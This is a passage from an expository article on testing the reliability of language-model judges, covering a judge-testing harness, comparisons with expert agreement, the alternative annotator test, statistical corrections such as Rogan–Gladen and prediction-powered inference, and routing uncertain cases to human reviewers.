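*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source tool from RAND, an American research organisation, that automates many of these checks. A language model rewrites sample texts, a second model checks the rewrites, and a person can accept, edit or reject them. Some rewrites change only the wording, layout or length. Others change the text so that it should receive the opposite verdict or a particular score. The tool then counts how often the judge's verdict matches the expected one.

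One study tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick on student essays and two sets of safety-related answers. No judge was reliable throughout. On the essays, which the judges scored from 1 to 6, they matched the expected score in only 37% to 53% of cases on average. When the researchers rewrote safety-related answers to deserve the opposite verdict, the judges matched the new verdict in 50% of cases on one set and 63% on the other.

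Dev and colleagues conclude that layout changes generally do more harm than wording changes. On the essays, 60% of scores matched the expected score after rewording, compared with between 35% and 53% after the three kinds of layout change. But only 37.5% matched when judges received exact copies of the essays, so layout may not have caused the lower match rates. The tool compares each score with the expected score, not with the judge's own earlier score, so a judge that is consistent but wrong also fails the layout test. Layout changes did lead to worse results than exact copies on one safety set, but on the other, rewording did much more harm than layout changes.

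These results are preliminary because most tests used about ten texts, so one verdict could move a judge's result by ten percentage points. Rank correlation also did not reflect some large scoring errors. On essays the team had lengthened, Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the expected scores but were off by an average of 1.3 points on the six-point scale.

The tool can also alter records of AI agents' work, which are closer to technical reports in length and complexity. For these records, the team used Claude Opus 4.5 instead of Sonnet, and it missed 5 of 16 planted violations. People had to edit 14 of the 16 altered records before the test, so anyone who generates such tests automatically should read them before using them.

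### How much do experts agree with each other?

A judge's agreement with experts has to be compared with the experts' agreement with each other. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) reports that the two committees in the 2014 NeurIPS experiment both accepted 22 of the 166 papers, both rejected 101, and disagreed on 43. They therefore agreed on 74% of the papers, with a kappa of 0.33.

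The judge in the worked example has a similar kappa, 0.36, but it makes very different mistakes. It stops 30% of the reports that the experts reject, whereas the second NeurIPS committee rejected 82% of the papers that the first one rejected. The committees disagreed mainly about which papers to accept. Matching the kappa between two experts therefore doesn't show that a judge can replace one of them.

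A judge's agreement with experts means little when the experts barely agree with each other. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) asked people and models to label astronomy research questions, for example by whether later work had "substantially resolved" them. The kappa between humans was only 0.17. The judge agreed with the expert slightly better than another human did, but neither did so reliably. Agreement among models was about 0.6, so measuring the judge against other models would have made it look more than three times as reliable.

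At the other extreme, the scores of nine human raters in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) had an average correlation of 0.967. If a judge disagrees with raters who agree this closely, disagreement among the raters is unlikely to be the reason.

Studies should also compare the judge and the experts with the same kind of target. They often compare the judge with the experts' combined verdict but compare the experts with each other individually. This tends to favor the judge, because a combined verdict is less noisy than a single expert's. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) instead compares one rater's scores with the median of the other raters' scores.

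Experts should also give their verdicts before seeing the judge's. In *A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026), five people reviewed a judge's scores and reasons for ten cases involving long reports, and marked 97.5% of them "reasonable". This shows that the reviewers found the judge's reasons persuasive, but they might have given quite different scores on their own.

### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turn the comparison with experts into a statistical test. It asks whether a judge represents a group of annotators about as well as one of its own members does:

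1. At least three people and the judge label the same texts. Between 50 and 100 texts are usually enough.
2. The tester leaves out one person and compares that person's label for each text with the labels of the others.
3. The tester compares the judge's label with the same people's labels.
4. The tester calculates how often the judge did at least as well as the person left out, and how often the person did at least as well as the judge. Ties count for both.
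5. The judge beats that person if its share is significantly higher than the person's share minus a margin. The margin allows for the judge's lower cost. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.1 for crowd workers.
6. The tester repeats this for every person, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it beats at least half of them.

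Suppose three experts label 100 reports, and the tester compares the judge with the first expert by how well each matches the other two. The judge matches them better on 12 reports, the first expert does on 18, and they tie on 70. Ties count for both, so the judge's share is 82% and the expert's is 88%. The test subtracts a margin from the expert's share before comparing the two. With a margin of 0.2, the judge counts as beating this expert, because 82% is significantly higher than 68%. With a margin of 0.1, it does not, because 82% is too close to 78%. Passing with the wider margin therefore doesn't mean that the judge is as good as an expert.

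The margin makes the test especially easy to pass when most reports in the sample are of the same quality. Suppose all three experts agree that 90 reports are good and 10 are bad. A judge that calls every report good ties with each expert on 90 reports and loses on 10. It does at least as well as each expert on 90% of the reports, while each expert does at least as well as the judge on 100%. With a margin of 0.2, that difference is small enough for the judge to pass.

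Similarly, in Calderon and colleagues' tests, people gave 89% of the summaries the top score for factual consistency. Mistral-7B, a small model that also gave mostly top scores, passed the test for this quality, although its scores across all four qualities tested had a correlation of only 0.12 with the human ones. Calderon and colleagues also offer a version of the test that gives more weight to rare labels, which is the better choice when most of the reports being judged are good.

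On nine of ten datasets, at least one of six models passed the test with at least one prompt. None passed on the tenth, the expert labels from MT-Bench, which is the benchmark behind the well-known 80% agreement figure. The models were from the GPT-4o generation, so these results are weak evidence about today's judges. A judge can also pass because the human annotators were careless, so a pass is convincing only if the tester reports who the annotators were and how well they agreed with each other.

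### What is harder with long documents

The original test needs the same people to label every text, which is difficult when each one takes hours to read. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, November 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws three human labels for each text, replaces one with the judge's, and checks whether agreement within the group falls by more than a small margin. About 100 texts are often enough. In tests of 18 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra, on 20 datasets, judges passed in 35.3% of 201 combinations with the default prompt.

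Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when agreement between the humans is below 0.2 on a scale similar to kappa, because even random labels can pass when agreement is very low. No test of this kind can detect a mistake that the humans and the judge share.

Each text still needs three human readings, so 100 reports would take 300 hours if a careful reading takes one hour. Calderon and colleagues offer an option that needs less expert time. It uses one expert's labels as the standard and tests whether the judge or a group of less qualified readers matches those labels better. The less qualified readers still have to read the reports, and if they are weak, the judge will look good by comparison.

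Bad reports are often the scarcest part of the sample. In the worked example, experts read 100 reports, but the judge's 30% rejection rate on bad reports is based on only ten. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65%. If the sample had 50 bad reports and the judge rejected 15, the range would narrow to 18–45%. To get more bad reports, testers can include drafts that experts rejected earlier. This changes raw agreement and kappa, but the separate rates for good and bad reports stay meaningful as long as the added drafts have typical faults.

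A single score for a whole document can also hide where the judge went wrong. Suppose an expert gives the sensor report's methods 9 and its conclusions 5, while the judge gives the methods 5 and the conclusions 9. Both may still give the report 7 overall, which would look like perfect agreement. In a loop, the judge would lead the writer to revise the sound methods section and leave the weak conclusions alone.

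Labels for individual sections or claims can show where a judge and experts disagree, but both must assess the same ones. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), experts and the judge often chose different claims as the most important in long reports. In a follow-up that matched the two tasks more closely, researchers and the judge agreed 69% of the time on whether the sources fully supported a claim. In 85% of the disagreements, the judge accepted a claim that the researchers did not consider fully supported. An overall score would not have shown that the judge was more lenient about evidence.

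Labelling sections also yields more labels per hour of reading, but 20 labels from one report are weaker evidence than 20 from different reports, because a judge that makes an error about the report's subject may get most of them wrong. The margin of error should therefore depend mainly on the number of documents. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) calculated its margin this way after 50 people with relevant training compared pairs of AI-written research reports. The judge, GPT-5.5, agreed with individual experts 68% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 58% of the time. But there were only ten pairs of reports, so the plausible range for the judge's agreement rate was 54% to 80%.

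## How can scores be corrected for a judge's mistakes?

A judge that passes too much bad work overstates the share of good reports in a batch. If experts have measured how often the judge passes bad reports and how often it fails good ones, simple algebra can remove this bias. Epidemiologists have long done the same for imperfect medical tests, using a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies the formula to language-model judges and adds a confidence interval, a range designed to contain the true share 95% of the time.

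### Deriving the correction

Let θ be the true share of good reports, q1 the judge's acceptance rate on good work and q0 its rejection rate on bad work. The reports that the judge passes include good ones, which make up θ × q1 of the batch, and bad ones that it wrongly accepts, which make up (1 − θ) × (1 − q0). The pass rate *p* is the sum:

*p* = θ × q1 + (1 − θ) × (1 − q0)

Solving for θ gives the correction:

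θ = (*p* + q0 − 1) ÷ (q0 + q1 − 1)

The regression that Jain and colleagues used on judges of programming feedback starts from the same relation.

The judge in the 100-report example had a q1 of 0.978 and a q0 of 0.30. If it passes 95% of a new batch, the true share of good reports is 0.25 ÷ 0.278, or 90%. If it passes 92%, the true share is 0.22 ÷ 0.278, or about 79%. A three-point drop in the pass rate therefore means an eleven-point drop in the share of good reports. The pass rate moves so little because this judge would pass 70% of reports even if all of them were bad.

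A raw pass rate can also be too low, because wrong rejections lower it while wrong acceptances raise it. For this judge, the two kinds of error cancel out when 97% of the reports are good, and below that level the pass rate is too high. Lee and colleagues' main example is a judge with a q1 of 0.9 and a q0 of 0.7, whose errors cancel out when 75% are good. If 90% of a batch were good, that judge would pass only 84% of the batch.

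### Why the correction fails with a weak judge

The denominator, q0 + q1 − 1, is called Youden's J, and it equals the judge's pass rate on good reports minus its pass rate on bad ones. When J is 0, the judge passes good and bad reports equally often, so its verdicts contain no information about quality. When J is slightly above 0, dividing by it magnifies every error. An error of one percentage point in the pass rate becomes 3.6 points in the corrected share with the example judge's J of 0.278, and would become 20 points with a J of 0.05.

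The error rates are estimates, and q0 in the example comes from only ten bad reports. The table shows how the corrected share would change if the judge had rejected a different number of those ten, with the pass rate on the new batch fixed at 92%.

| Bad reports rejected | q0 | Corrected share of good reports |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 0.10 | 26% |
| 2 of 10 | 0.20 | 67% |
| 3 of 10 | 0.30 | 79% |
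| 4 of 10 | 0.40 | 85% |
| 6 of 10 | 0.60 | 90% |

After three rejections in ten, the tester can't rule out any of these values of q0, because the plausible range runs from 7% to 65%. At 7%, the formula returns a negative share. Negative shares also occur in practice. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used a judge to check whether the titles that models recommended existed in a catalogue. For one catalogue, the labelled set contained only three titles that were not in the catalogue, and three of the four corrected rates came out negative.

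### The confidence interval

Suppose the judge reads *n* new reports, and experts have labelled m1 good reports and m0 bad ones. Lee and colleagues calculate the variance of the corrected share as follows:

variance = [*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − θ)² × q0(1 − q0)/m0 + θ² × q1(1 − q1)/m1] ÷ (q0 + q1 − 1)²

The term with *n* reflects the chance involved in which reports ended up in the new batch, and the terms with m0 and m1 reflect uncertainty about the judge's error rates. The standard error is the square root of the variance. The interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate, with small adjustments that help when there are few labels.

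If the judge passes 92% of 1,000 new reports, the interval based on the 100 labelled reports from the example runs from 63% to 100%. Having the judge read 100,000 new reports instead would raise the lower end only to 65%, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the labels.

The method works as intended when its assumptions hold. Lee and colleagues simulated their example judge 10,000 times at each of 21 values of the true share, with 1,000 new cases and 200 labelled ones. The corrected intervals contained the true share about 95% of the time, while intervals around the raw pass rate almost never did, except at a few of those values.

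### Dividing expert labels between good and bad reports

Because the formula uses the judge's two error rates separately, experts can label extra bad reports on purpose. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten of each kind and then dividing the total by this rule:

m0 ÷ m1 ≈ (1/*p* − 1) × √((1 − q0) ÷ (1 − q1))

For the example judge, with 200 labels and a pass rate of 92%, minimising the full variance formula gives a split of about 90 bad reports and 110 good ones. The rule gives 66 and 134, but it assumes that q0 and q1 are both close to 1, and this judge's q0 is only 0.30. A random sample of 200 reports from this batch would contain only about 42 bad ones.

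Even with the better division, the interval would run from about 68% to 94%. More labels can't fully make up for a judge that passes most bad work.

### When experts alone do better

The same experts could instead read a random sample of the new reports and ignore the judge. If they found 79 of 100 sampled reports good, the margin of error would give a range of about 71% to 87%, much narrower than the 63% to 100% range from the judge's corrected scores.

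Lee and colleagues work out when the corrected judge is more precise than experts alone, assuming the judge can read unlimited cases. If q0 and q1 are equal, both must be at least 85% for the judge to help, and at 85% it helps only when about half the work is good. If both are 90%, it helps when the true share of good work is between 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena comparisons met the condition, although stronger ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. GPT-4.1-mini did meet it on AlpacaEval, an easier set of chatbot answers.

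### Prediction-powered inference

Many judges give scores instead of verdicts. Lee and colleagues extend their formula to rating scales by estimating how often each expert score receives each judge score. A six-point scale requires a table of 36 rates, so this takes many labels. Prediction-powered inference is simpler because it corrects only the judge's average error. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, give the basic form:

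corrected average = judge's average on the new reports + (experts' average − judge's average, both on the labelled reports)

Suppose a judge gives 1,000 new reports an average score of 7.8. On 50 reports that experts also scored, the judge averages 8.0 and the experts average 6.9. The judge's scores on those 50 average 1.1 points too high, so the corrected average for the new reports is 6.7.

The precision depends on how much the judge's error varies between reports. A judge that scored every report 1.1 points too high would, once corrected, be as useful as a perfect one. If the standard deviation is 1.2 points for the error and 0.8 for the judge's scores, the margin is about 0.34 points on each side. Using the 50 expert labels alone would give a margin of 0.42 if the expert scores had a standard deviation of 1.5.

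A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge a weight, λ:

corrected average = experts' average on the labelled reports + λ × (judge's average on the new reports − judge's average on the labelled reports)

A weight of 1 gives the basic method, and a weight of 0 ignores the judge. In theory, with the best weight, the estimate is at least as precise as one from the expert labels alone, but in practice the tester has to estimate that weight from the labels.

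Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compared these methods on pass/fail data. They proved that in large samples PPI++ is at least as precise as the basic method, which is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen formula unless the judge is perfect. They also had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 judge three sets of Chatbot Arena comparisons, using human votes on a tenth of each set as labels. The average 90% interval for a model's win rate was between 0.76 and 0.96 wide with Rogan–Gladen, 0.35 and 0.44 with the basic method, and 0.27 and 0.30 with PPI++.

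An interval 0.96 wide rules out almost nothing. Even with PPI++, these judges seem to have added no precision. Each set had only 41 to 49 labels, and by the usual formula, that many human votes alone would give an interval about 0.25 wide.

For numerical scores, Chen and colleagues recommend estimating the average expert score for each judge score. If experts give an average of 5 to reports the judge scores 8, and an average of 8 to those it scores 9, subtracting one fixed amount from every judge score wastes information. In simulations with a similarly uneven scale, subtracting a fixed amount still gave valid intervals, but the recommended method gave narrower ones.

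Dorner and colleagues showed that the largest share of expert labels any such method can save equals the squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. In the 100-report example, the correlation is 0.38, so the judge could save at most 15% of the labels. They also proved that, in pass/fail evaluation, a judge can't save more than half the labels if it is no more accurate at the task than the model it evaluates. This limit is likely to apply when a loop uses one model as both writer and judge.

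### The error rates must stay the same

The two corrections can give different answers from the same data. In the 100-report example, the judge passed 95% and the experts passed 90%, so prediction-powered inference would subtract five points from any new pass rate, turning 92% into 87%. The Rogan–Gladen formula would turn the same 92% into 79%.

Which estimate is better depends on why the pass rate fell from 95% to 92%. If the labelled and new reports are random samples from the same source, the drop is probably chance, and 87% is better. If the new batch really contains more bad reports, 79% is better, because most of the judge's errors come from passing bad reports and its average error therefore grows. Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan–Gladen formula because it stays unbiased when the mix of good and bad work changes.

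The correction works only if q0 and q1 are the same on the new reports as on the labelled ones. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows what can happen when they differ. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered biology questions, and Gemma's accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher. The judge, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers and only 0.09 on Gemma's. Its raw verdicts put Qwen ahead by 12.7 points. Correcting both models with one shared set of error rates increased this false lead to 33 points, with an interval from 19 to 49. With separate labels for each model, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead at 14.9 points, about three times the true difference.

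First and revised drafts in a loop can differ in the same way. Suppose 79% of the first drafts are good and the example judge passes 92%. The writer then removes the faults the judge can detect, without making any bad draft good. The judge now rejects only 10% of the bad drafts instead of 30%, so its pass rate rises to 96%. With the old error rates, the formula estimates that 94% of the revised drafts are good. The true share is still 79%, so the correction produces a false gain of 15 points, compared with four points in the raw pass rate.

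If a loop runs until the judge approves, the pass rate on its final drafts is always 100%, and for the example judge the formula then returns an impossible 108%. Experts need to label a sample of the final drafts, and a judge that was not used in the revisions can score the rest.

Other changes can also make old error rates invalid:

- **A new judge version or prompt.** This is the cheapest to fix. The new judge can reread the reports that experts have already labelled, and the tester can recalculate both rates without new expert work.
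- **A new subject.** Mistral Large's J on Gemma's answers was 0.40 in mathematics and 0.09 in biology. Labels from reports on temperature sensors may therefore reveal little about the same judge's errors on reports about software.
- **A new writer.** Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained small judges on answers by older, weaker models to difficult mathematics problems. When the judges assessed answers by newer, stronger models, accuracy fell in all nine combinations of judge and training method, by 0.9 to 6.2 points.

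If a judge's errors depend on something measurable, such as length, Lee and colleagues suggest estimating error rates separately for short and long texts, correcting each group's score and then combining the results. This requires enough texts labelled good and enough labelled bad in every group. Fiedler recommends publishing q0, q1 and J with their intervals, along with the size and origin of the labelled set, and making weaker claims when J is low. These figures can't prove that a correction is safe. In mathematics, the difference in J between the two models could have been due to chance, but using the same error rates for both gave Qwen a false lead of 8.9 points when the models were practically level.

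### Sending uncertain cases to a person

Correcting an average doesn't correct individual verdicts. If the example judge passes 920 of 1,000 reports, the formula implies that 208 of the 1,000 are bad. The judge rejected about 62 of these and passed the other 146, but the calculation doesn't identify which reports those 146 are.

One remedy is to accept the judge's verdict only when it is confident and send the other cases to a person. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, use labelled cases to decide how confident the judge must be. They start with a very strict threshold and lower it gradually, stopping before the upper confidence limit on the error rate exceeds the target. They measure confidence by having the judge simulate several annotators, using examples of their past choices, and checking whether the resulting verdicts agree. Cases where a cheap judge is not confident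 enough go to a stronger one, and some remain undecided.

They tested this on pairs of summaries, with 500 labelled pairs and a target of 90% agreement with people. The system met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 random trials and gave verdicts on 55.7% of the pairs. GPT-4 alone, with a threshold that only just met the target on the labelled pairs, succeeded in 47.5% of trials. People would need to decide the 44% of pairs on which the system gave no verdict, which is a lot of reading if each case is a long report.

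*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) measures uncertainty by showing the judge each pair in both orders and averaging its probabilities, so a judge that changes its preference with the order counts as uncertain. For a target error rate of 10%, the rule allows at most nine wrong verdicts among 100 accepted labelled cases. The error rate on new cases was between 9.7% and 9.9%. This guarantee, too, holds only if the new cases resemble the labelled ones, so revision can break it.

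A limit on the overall error rate also wouldn't stop the example judge from passing bad reports. It made only nine mistakes on 100 reports, so a 10% limit would allow it to decide every case alone. An editor who wants to stop bad reports should set the threshold by the share of known bad reports that would pass without a person reading them.

Asking a judge how sure it is can be a poor way to find doubtful cases. In Lail (2026), *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, GPT-5.6 Terra read descriptions of weighted three-sided dice and predicted the results of 100 rolls. Its average stated confidence was 91 out of 100 when the description contained no useful information and its predictions were far off. Its confidence was 15 when the description was detailed and its predictions were almost perfect.

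Lail also separates a judge's ignorance from real disagreement among experts. One expert can settle a question about a thermometer's calibration standard that the judge doesn't know, but another label won't resolve a dispute among experts about whether a conclusion is too strong. On sentence pairs that 100 people had each labelled, sending out for labelling the cases where the judge seemed most ignorant removed 83% more error than sending out those with the highest total uncertainty. But choosing the cases with the fewest existing labels worked about as well.

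In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) accepted a fast judge's confident verdicts and sent the rest to a slower reasoning judge. On 1,610 pairs, the combination was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 at 41% of the cost. The evidence is less encouraging for technical reports, because confidence was a weaker guide to whether a verdict was correct when the judges assessed prose without a reference answer, and most reports have none.

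People should therefore also read a random sample of the reports that the judge passes with confidence, because otherwise nobody would discover its mistakes there. The uncertain cases can't serve as this sample. They are unusually hard, so the judge's error rates on them don't apply to the rest.
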